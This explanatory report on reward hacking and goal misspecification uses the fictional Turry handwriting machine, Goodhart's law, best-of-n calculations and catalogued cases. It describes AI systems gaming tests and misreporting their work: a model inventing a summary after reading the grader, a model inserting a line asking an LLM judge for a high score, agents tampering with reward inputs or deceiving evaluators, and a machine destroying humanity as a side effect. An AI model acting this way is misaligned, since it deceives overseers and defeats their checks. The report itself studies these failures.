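# Reward hacking and misspecified goals: the case of a machine told to write a note

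## What is the story of the handwriting machine, and what is wrong with its goal?

Reward hacking happens when a computer system scores well on the measure its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) recounts a real case in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is hard, and the arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the way the designers specified the task, because the learning algorithm did its job by finding a way to earn the reward.

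Many people outside the field met this idea through the story of Turry, a machine whose only job is to practise one handwritten note. The blogger Tim Urban told the story in 2015, in the second part of his introduction to machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on Wait But Why. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) guessed that Urban's two posts were among the most-read introductions to the subject since a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil nine years earlier. Muehlhauser, who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the long-term safety of AI, agreed with most of what Urban wrote but corrected many details.

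### The story

Robotica is a start-up of fifteen people. Its most promising product, Turry, is a simple AI system with a mechanical arm that writes on small cards. The business plan is based on marketing mail. People are much more likely to open and read a letter if the address and text look handwritten, so companies should pay well for a machine with convincing handwriting. The engineers have Turry write the same test note, "We love our customers. ~Robotica", over and over. Turry prints the sentence and writes the company's name in cursive to practice both styles.

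The engineers load thousands of handwriting samples into Turry and automate its practice. Turry writes a note, photographs it and compares the photograph with the samples. A note that looks enough like them gets the rating GOOD, any other note gets BAD, and each rating helps Turry improve. The engineers also give Turry one goal in words: "Write and test as many notes as you can, as quickly as you can". Under the same goal, Turry must also keep learning new ways to improve its accuracy and efficiency.

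Within a couple of weeks, Turry's handwriting starts to look believable. Turry is also improving faster, because the engineers have tried something new in its self-improvement code. It devises an algorithm that scans its stored images three times faster than before. The engineers upload some books and articles to teach it English, and they enjoy talking to it. One day they ask a routine question about what else would help. Turry usually asks for more samples or more memory, but this time it asks for a large library of casual English so that it can write with the slang and loose grammar of real people.

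The quick way to supply that is to connect Turry to the internet. Company rules forbid this for any self-learning system, but competitors are close behind and Turry seems far below human level, so the team connects it for an hour and then disconnects it. A month later everyone in the office dies, and by the end of that day so does everyone else on Earth. Urban explains the killing by instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which a system pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Over the following year Turry and many microscopic builders turn much of the planet into solar panels, copies of Turry, pens and paper. Mile-high stacks of cards cover the ground, with the same friendly sentence on every card, and Turry begins launching probes to do the same elsewhere.

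### Three goals where there seems to be one

An intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Robotica wanted mail that people open, but nobody had written that down. The goal sentence set targets for quantity, speed and accuracy, and the rating measured how closely a photograph matched stored samples.

While Turry is in the lab, these three seem the same, but they can differ for particular cards. A card in an odd, blotchy hand, unlike any sample, might charm everyone who receives it, which is what Robotica wants, but the loop would return BAD. A flawless card that nobody ever posts gets GOOD and adds one to the total but earns the company nothing, and by the end of the story every card is like this.

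The rating also has a maximum, because a note either passes the threshold or doesn't, and a passing note can't score any higher. The machine has a reason to use a second planet's worth of paper only if the total number of notes matters, and the phrase "as many notes as you can" makes that total part of the goal. Urban states the goal inconsistently. When he repeats the goal sentence later in the post, he drops the words about efficiency, a small change. Elsewhere he describes Turry as wanting to be good at writing "that one note", which is a different goal. A machine might become good at writing one note, but it can never finish writing as many notes as possible, and that command leads Turry to cover the Earth in paper.

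The story also leaves unclear how a written goal would come to control the machine's behavior. Urban says that an AI system's motivation is whatever its programmers made it. Muehlhauser objected that most AI systems of 2015 had no overall goal; Apple's assistant Siri, as far as he could tell, worked from a long list of rules about which output to give to which request. And in a machine that learns from ratings, the ratings shape its behavior, so a sentence typed in alongside them may have no effect. The story fits current systems fairly well on this point, though. Developers now take models that have learned from vast amounts of internet text and train them further with rewards, and users give those models tasks in ordinary sentences. Nothing guarantees that these instructions agree with the rewards used in training.

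### The terms, with handwriting examples

Turry's practice loop is a form of reinforcement learning, training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The robot's explicit objective is to collect reward, while its owner's wish for a clean house with everything where it belongs remains implicit. If the designers reward the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

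Urban's loop is close to what engineers really build. *CalliRewrite* (2024) describes a robot calligrapher that learns to handle three writing tools, among them a flat-tip marker and a brush. Its reward includes penalties for overrunning the edges of a character, and a final payment for likeness to the original. The developers compute that likeness as

area that both shapes share ÷ area that the two shapes cover together,

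so that a perfect copy gives 1 and a complete miss gives 0, and they multiply the final payment by 80 to make the learning algorithm more sensitive to it. *What is the Reward for Handwriting?* (2020) recounts an older system in which the reward was similarity to a reference sample plus a term for the strain on the writer's shoulder and elbow. Neither reward has anything to do with a reader.

Each of these rewards is a proxy, something measurable that developers score a system on in place of the goal they intend. A sensible proxy can still miss things. The overlap formula, taken alone, ignores the order of the strokes, so a character drawn backwards earns the same reward as one drawn properly if the ink lands in the same place.

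The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misspecification as a failure in which the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer intended. Robotica's stated objective is misspecified from the first day because it sets no upper limit and doesn't mention customers. Misspecification is a property of the objective, so it can exist for years without causing harm.

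Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended goal. If Turry shrank its notes to the size of a grain of rice because small notes take less time, it would be gaming the instruction to write as many as possible. Language models do similar things. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an example in which a user asks for a haiku about nature and says it will be graded on syllable structure and the number of nature-related words. The resulting poem, which opens "Tree tree tree tree tree", has the right number of syllables and many nature-related words.

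Reward hacking is specification gaming of a reward or score that some process is optimising. Suppose Turry learns that the safest way to get a GOOD rating is to copy one stored sample stroke for stroke. Every card then passes, which raises the score but makes Robotica's product worse, because the cards are identical down to the wobble in the second "o" and anyone who receives two can tell that a machine wrote both.

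In reward tampering, a system raises its score by interfering with the process that measures it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from gaming and divides it by where the interference happens. A system may tamper with the input to the reward function, the program that turns observations into a score. Turry would do this by photographing an old human sample instead of the card it had just written, so that the comparison ran correctly but on false evidence. A system may also tamper with the function itself. Turry would do this by changing the threshold to zero, so that any scribble counted as GOOD. Slipping its own cards into the library of samples would probably also count as tampering with the function, because the paper includes interference with the feedback that trains a reward function.

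In practice, gaming and tampering overlap. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They discuss this as a flaw in learning from human feedback, but it could equally be described as tampering with what the evaluator saw.

In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct, but the system still learns the wrong goal because that goal also fitted the training cases. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited them in that order, so the agent earned reward by following it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong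 order. The agent competently followed that one too, although it could observe the negative reward it was receiving.

Turry is a natural candidate for this because every practice card carries the same five words. Even with a perfect rating system, Turry would earn the same ratings whether its goal was "write the given text in a human-looking hand" or "write *We love our customers. ~Robotica*". The difference would show when a client ordered a card with different text, such as a birthday card.

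*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, names specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as the two possible sources of misalignment, a system's tendency to act against its designers' intentions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both a bad objective and bad generalisation. An example would be a Turry that traced a single sample and knew only one sentence.

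A judge is a language model that developers use to score another model's output, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Robotica could replace its image comparison with a judge and ask it whether each card looks neat, natural and human. That would catch the grain-of-rice note, but the machine could then raise its score by writing text meant to influence the judge. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* includes the example of a model that inserts a line declaring that its response deserves a high score when it knows that a language model will do the marking. A held-out measure is an independent check of quality that plays no part in the optimisation. The obvious one for Robotica was to post a few hundred cards to strangers and count how many they opened, but nobody in the story thinks of it.

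### One term, several meanings

Writers disagree about what "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" cover. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploiting a reward during training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation, even after training. They prefer "specification gaming" for what finished models do, and define it as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on an evaluation function.

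One of their tests shows why the choice of word matters. A model had to work through a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and one file was empty. It was told that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. This was cheating by any ordinary standard, but the model received no reward and was not being trained during the test.

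METR, a group that tests AI systems, calls this kind of behavior reward hacking. It notes in a footnote that its tests give the models no reward, and it interprets the cheating as evidence of what they learned in earlier training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* disputes that inference. Models can learn to cheat in other ways, for instance from documents about cheating, or from sound training that teaches persistence but generalizes badly. The post proposes "task gaming" for cheating on a task that someone has set in words, and would reserve "reward hacking" for exploiting a faulty training reward.

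From here on, this report uses "specification gaming" as the broad term, which includes the invented summary. It uses "reward hacking" only when a process raises the gamed score, whether by training a model, picking the best of many drafts, or repeatedly revising a draft. This definition is broader than the one the post proposes and narrower than METR's usage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea mathematically, which is relevant to why optimizing a measure makes it less reliable.

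### Turry never cheats

Turry behaves surprisingly well by these definitions. It never holds an old sample up to the camera or changes the threshold. It writes real notes in ink, and nothing in Urban's text suggests that any of them earned its rating by a trick. A machine whose only goal was GOOD ratings might have kept showing the camera one old card instead of writing new ones.

The problem is what Robotica left out of the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this the problem of negative side effects. The designer describes one task and so "implicitly expresses indifference" towards the rest of the environment. For example, if a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the objective admits some clever, easy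 solution that perverts the designer's intent, as when a cleaning robot switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess.

Humanity in Urban's story is like the vase in Amodei and colleagues' example, because the machine destroys it as a side effect of pursuing its goal. So under their division, the best-known popular story of a machine that follows its goal too literally is a case of goal misspecification through side effects, and hardly one of reward hacking. It still counts as specification gaming under the broad definition, because Turry satisfies the literal wording of its goal even though no customers are left alive to receive the notes.

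Robotica could have improved the goal by adding that the machine must write no more notes than clients order, use only paper the company has bought, and harm nobody. But Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can list in advance everything a machine should leave undisturbed. They suggest that designers really mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and nobody knows how to write out all those constraints. Even the Lego task needs more conditions than one would expect. Krakovna and colleagues add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They note that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

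It also follows that Turry was unfriendly from the start, in the usual sense of the word, but at first lacked the power to do harm. Muehlhauser made this point in correcting Urban, who had written that the machine began as "Friendly" and at some point turned "Unfriendly". Urban comes close to the same view later in his post, where Turry continues with its task as it grows more capable. The engineers' happy weeks in the lab were therefore no evidence that the goal was sound, because a slow arm with a stack of blank cards could not write enough notes for the missing limit to matter.

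### What has to be true

The story works as a warning only if four separate claims are true, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The measure differs from the aim. Robotica's rating and its goal sentence both leave out the reader of the mail. For the warning to carry beyond Robotica, gaps like this must be common, and hard to close by careful drafting.
2. Pressure exploits the difference. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for, or trains towards, a higher score. The claim is that more of it steers a system into the gap, even if weaker pressure would have produced decent work. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target, is the familiar short form.
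3. Self-improvement enlarges the difference. Turry rewrites its own methods, and the improved Turry makes the next improvement, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Almost nobody in AI was working directly on such systems in 2015, according to Muehlhauser. The story requires that the loop multiply the machine's power while leaving the faulty goal as it was, or making it worse.
4. The result is catastrophic. A gap between measure and aim might cost Robotica some ink, a client or the whole company. Urban needs it to cost everything, from a task as small as a five-word card.

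## Why does pushing harder on a measure make the result worse?

Suppose Robotica replaces Turry with a program that drafts notes and a scorer that marks each draft out of ten. Plain notes make up 80% of the drafts, and readers would value them at 5, which is also the scorer's mark. Another 19% are good notes, worth 8 to readers and marked at 8. The remaining 1% are trick notes, which are worthless to readers but get 10 because each contains something the scorer overrates. The scorer's mark therefore matches the value to readers for 99% of the drafts.

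Robotica then uses best-of-n: the program writes n drafts, and the company posts the one with the highest score. A plain note goes out only when all n drafts are plain, which has probability 0.8ⁿ. The probability that no draft is a trick is 0.99ⁿ, so a good note goes out with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ. In every other case at least one draft is a trick, and the trick wins. This gives

expected score = 5 × 0.8ⁿ + 8 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ) + 10 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

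expected true value = 5 × 0.8ⁿ + 8 × (0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ) + 0 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

With ten drafts the three probabilities are 0.107, 0.797 and 0.096. The expected score is 0.537 + 6.376 + 0.956 = 7.87, and the expected true value is 0.537 + 6.376 = 6.91.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that a trick note wins | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.62 | 5.52 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.87 | 6.91 |
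| 100 | 63.4% | 9.27 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | about 0 |

Robotica gets the best results by choosing from ten drafts. With 37 or more, it would do better to post a single draft without looking at its score. The drafting program has no intent to deceive and produces trick notes at the same 1% rate throughout, but picking the highest-scoring draft from a larger batch makes a trick note more likely to be posted. A manager who watches only the score sees it improve as the number of drafts grows, and a spot check might not help, because twenty random drafts contain no trick note about 82% of the time.

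### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and covers several different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together.

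Regressional effects come from noise. Turry's photographs vary with the light, so a card's score is its real likeness to human writing plus some luck. The top card out of a thousand is probably good, but it probably also had flattering light, and it will look worse on a doormat than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

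Extremal effects appear when optimisation moves a system outside the range where people have seen the measure work. Among the human samples, slightly uneven letters may look more natural than perfectly even ones, but a machine that keeps increasing the unevenness ends up with an unreadable scrawl. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The measure may be a simplification whose errors are too small to notice in ordinary cases, or the relationship may really change past some boundary, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The trick notes are an extremal case because they are rare among ordinary drafts but common among winners.

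Causal effects arise because acting on a measure is different from observing it. Robotica's business plan depends on people opening handwritten envelopes, presumably because someone who addresses an envelope by hand usually knows the recipient. A machine can produce the handwriting when the sender doesn't know the recipient, and once enough companies have bought one, a handwritten address will no longer suggest a personal letter. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they change the wind.

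Adversarial effects occur only when another party has goals of its own. If Robotica paid a clerk for every card rated GOOD, the clerk might hold photocopies of the samples up to the camera. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. It is less clear when a learning machine's behavior counts as adversarial. A machine that finds a flaw in its scorer by chance resembles the trick-note example, while one that models the scorer and works to mislead it is closer to the clerk.

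### Does the result fall, or only stop improving?

Noise alone often can't produce the fall in the table. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the simplest case, in which the score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). On average,

true value above its mean = score above its mean × Var(true value) ÷ (Var(true value) + Var(noise)),

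where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and lighting vary equally, a card that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better than an average card. That is a disappointment, but quality still rises whenever the score does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of a measure is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the gap between measure and goal is very large, and that long tails make harm more likely.

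If the note-writer's trick note were really worth 8 and the scorer marked it at 10, the expected true value would rise towards 8 and level off, while the score kept rising to 10. The extra drafts would waste money without making the post worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar result from a working system. After the prompt was revised to use vocabulary that a judge favoured, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

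### Which measures are safe to push on?

Skalse and colleagues looked for proxies that a designer could optimise without any risk of this kind. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for what a system does in each situation, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

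The proxy and the true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Very few proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. A constant reward is safe but useless because it favours no policy over another. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

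The condition is so strict because of random mixtures. Suppose a blank card is worth 0, a plain note 5 and a good note 8, and a scorer marks them 0, 5 and 12, which puts them in the right order. A machine that always writes plain notes averages 5 in both score and value. A machine that flips a coin between a good note and a blank card averages 6 in score but only 4 in value, so the worse machine gets the higher score. For single cards like these, the only informative score that rules out every such reversal is a positive multiple of the true value, plus or minus a constant.

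Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an informative proxy that is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. A simplification, meaning a proxy that ignores some of the true reward's distinctions and adds none of its own, exists only under further conditions. As an example, they describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom alone is safe in their sense. Rewarding it for the attic alone isn't, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, since the strict result applies to them as well.

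Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict because it counts reversals that no training run would ever find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes solves climate change instead, which earns a low proxy reward and a very high true one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add that a hackable proxy may still lead to a beneficial outcome, though a less good one than another policy would have achieved. To judge harm, they compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent.

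*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition closer to engineering practice. Designers pick a proxy because it seems to work for ordinary behaviour. For example, average speed in a traffic simulation is a sensible stand-in for short journeys as long as people drive normally. The paper therefore fixes a base policy, such as normal driving, and calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

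By this definition the note scorer is a fairly good proxy, because its marks correlate with true value at about 0.70 across single drafts. Choosing the best of 10 drafts is not hacking, since it gives a true value of 6.91, compared with 5.52 for a single draft. Hacking begins at 37 drafts. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty for straying from the base policy can guarantee a minimum improvement, and that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. Marklund and colleagues object that the base policy is a free choice, and that falling slightly short of a very good one may do no harm.

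Neither definition takes much account of whether the scorer rates outputs too high or too low, which matters a great deal in practice. An optimiser selects outputs that the scorer overrates and passes over those it underrates. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, observe that most catalogued cases of reward hacking involve over-optimistic rewards, and that correcting a few of these rewards may be enough to restore good behaviour. In the note example, it would be enough to correct the score for trick notes to 0, and the expected true value would then rise towards 8 as the number of drafts grew.

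### When the goal leaves something out

The note scorer has a flaw in one place, while Robotica's written goal omits most of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this omission with a world that has several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so at some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A robot receives an objective that mentions only some of the attributes.

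If the robot's optimisation settles, it leaves every unmentioned attribute at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, it passes through a point where all four equal 5 and the total is 20, then continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the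 others reach 0, where the total is 14.1. The objective rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1, but the designers end up worse off than they began.

The loss stops there because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero in this version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and no amount of the other attributes may make up for its endless decline. (In their terms, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that offer at least that much must form a closed and bounded set.) Under those conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives utility below any given level. Urban's story follows a similar pattern, with Turry drawing on resources that the goal never mentions. But the result assumes a machine that can carry its optimisation through to the end, and the story has to supply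 that ability separately.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a bolder claim. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the method of training, and that this follows from axioms no researcher should want to deny. Four of them lead to the main result:

- Quality has several dimensions.
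- The evaluation reports fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.

In their model the agent divides its effort according to a weight for each quality:

weight on a measured quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's real importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent instead of the real goal. Suppose a note should be legible and warm, both qualities matter equally, and each equals the square root of the hours spent on it. With two hours, the best plan is to spend one on each, for a total quality of 2. If the evaluation covers only legibility, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for legibility and 0.5 for warmth. The agent then spends 96 minutes on legibility and 24 on warmth, and total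 quality falls to about 1.90.

The axioms do not establish this on their own. The second requires only that the evaluation produce fewer numbers than there are qualities, and Wang and Huang do not restrict how it combines the qualities. A single mark equal to legibility plus warmth would meet this requirement, yet an agent that maximised it would spend an hour on each quality, with no distortion. The proof works because Wang and Huang also assume, when they write down the weights, that some qualities count for nothing in the evaluation and that each quality needs its own effort. If writing slowly made a note both more legible and warmer, an agent that wrote slowly to improve measured legibility would also increase warmth. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken the effect, although they expect some of it to remain.

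They also anticipate the objection about a single overall mark, and reply that one number throws away the most information and lets the agent improve in only one direction. But one direction is enough if it is the direction of the true goal. Their result therefore holds only when the measure leaves out part of that goal, which is probably often. Nobody has a reliable measure of warmth, so real evaluations omit it, and an agent under pressure will then put less effort into it.

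The same reservation applies to their fifth axiom, about agents that use tools. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, from 45 pairs among ten tools to 4,950 among a hundred. Wang and Huang conclude that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of possible failures unless spending on it grows just as fast. That follows if every interaction needs its own test, but a count of opened letters would reveal any failure that kept letters from being opened, whichever tools caused it.

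### The curves that researchers measured

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured the rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used the GPT-3 series, so their numbers are out of date, but later work still refers to the curves. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise a language model against its predictions. Testing how far this can go would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the large "gold" model.

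They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes the outputs that the optimised system produces, finds how many times likelier each has become than it was at the start, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. With d for the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

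best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up and R is 0 at the start. For best-of-n the curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where all the benefit of optimisation has gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. (Gao and colleagues note that this second formula probably fails very close to the start.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

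Best-of-n has the advantage that its distance from the base model has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Taking the best of n samples can make any output at most n times as likely, which gives the log n term. The formula subtracts a term because most winners gain less than that. Ten samples give a distance of 1.40, a thousand give 5.91, and 60,000 give only about 10. Gao and colleagues treat the formula as exact, whereas Wahi treats it as an upper limit. Wahi's version is right in general because outputs can tie. In the note example, where most drafts do tie, the real distance for ten drafts is 1.14. With any number of drafts, it cannot exceed log 100, about 4.61, because one base draft in a hundred is already a trick.

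Larger proxy models and more training data both reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but did not over-optimise more. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically exploit a proxy harder, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

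They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what people choose when they compare answers and what they want.

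### When more pressure does no harm

A scorer can be wrong about every note and still do no damage. Wahi gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If a lenient scorer adds 2 points to every mark, best-of-n still picks the same note as it would with a perfect scorer, because it uses only the order of the notes, and that hasn't changed. The scorer that marked a good note at 12 instead of 8 misled anyone who compared average scores, but it would never make best-of-n choose a worse note. Whether a faulty measure is safe can therefore depend on the method of optimisation.

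Quality also doesn't have to rise before it falls. Wahi draws on earlier work on best-of-n to list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by recovery. Wahi also calculates two of these exactly for a system with five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates rare, poor outputs, the average true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. When the scorer instead overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, even choosing the higher-scoring of two samples lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

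This also limits how well distance indicates danger. In another of Wahi's examples, a system that has moved 0.28 from its base in KL divergence is overrated less than one that has moved only 0.013, because the larger move is away from the scorer's mistake and the smaller one is towards it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain all such cases with a single account, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human aims involve many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and an evaluation compresses them into a score. Different behaviours then receive the same score, so a valid proof and an invented one may look equally good. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards whichever behaviour earns the score more easily. The model and its evaluator also adapt to each other over repeated rounds, and may settle on shared blind spots instead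 of removing them.

The account is a useful way to sort cases. It explains, for instance, why models drift towards length and polite formatting, features that survive the compression and are easy to produce. But Wang and colleagues go further and call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising through such a bottleneck. Wahi disagrees, arguing that a single score can preserve everything needed to put outputs in the right order.

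More compression can even help. Suppose that Robotica's scorer, like Turry's, rated drafts only GOOD or BAD, with GOOD replacing any mark of 8 or above out of ten. Good notes and trick notes would now tie, and Robotica would choose among them at random. Since there are 19 good notes for every trick note, the expected true value with ten drafts would be 7.32, compared with 6.91 under the finer scale, and would level off at 7.6 as the number of drafts grew. The coarser rating contains less information, but it removes the trick notes' advantage. This protection depends on the mix of drafts staying the same. A program that learned from its ratings might shift toward trick notes because they were quicker to write, and every one of them would still be rated GOOD.

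## What do the catalogues of specification gaming show, and what can they not show?

Gao and colleagues built a set-up in which they could watch a measure fail. For examples from other researchers' projects, people usually turn to a spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, put online in April 2018 and introduced in a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. It began with about 30 cases, which Krakovna took from earlier lists by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Joel Lehman, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others. She invited readers to submit more through an online form.

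### Where the cases come from

The list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, gives each case one row, with columns for a title, a short description, a link to a picture or video if there is one, the authors, the original source, and the person or list that passed the case on. Krakovna includes only behaviour that clearly exploits the stated objective, and leaves out results that are merely surprising or poor. For example, a simulated creature that researchers bred for speed qualifies because it grew very tall and got its speed by falling over, but a creature that just walks badly would not.

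A public copy of the list from 29 April 2024 has 62 entries. The oldest date from the early 1980s, 32 are from 2017 to 2019, and only one, from 2021, is later. The dates probably have more to do with when people were sending in cases than with when systems gamed their objectives, since systems did not stop doing so in 2020.

Fourteen of the entries trace back to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), in which Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with small random changes, scores the copies and lets the best scorers reproduce. Nobody designs the winner, so researchers may not learn what their score actually rewarded until they examine the winner.

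DeepMind's 2020 article, by Krakovna and colleagues, counted around 60 cases of specification gaming and used a few of them to explain why it happens. The three best-known catalogues share much of their material, so they are not three independent bodies of evidence.

### Six cases

In the video game Coast Runners, an agent was supposed to finish a boat race as quickly as possible. A learner that starts with random moves may hardly ever reach the finish, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. This agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

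Krakovna and colleagues explain that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". A bicycle-riding agent from 1998, also on the list, makes the idea easier to see. It earned reward for progress towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away. Suppose it rides a loop that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back:

reward for one lap = 10 + 0 = 10

The agent duly learned to circle. A potential-based reward assigns a value Φ to every position and pays the agent the change in that value, so going backwards costs exactly what going forwards earned:

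reward for one lap = 10 − 10 = 0

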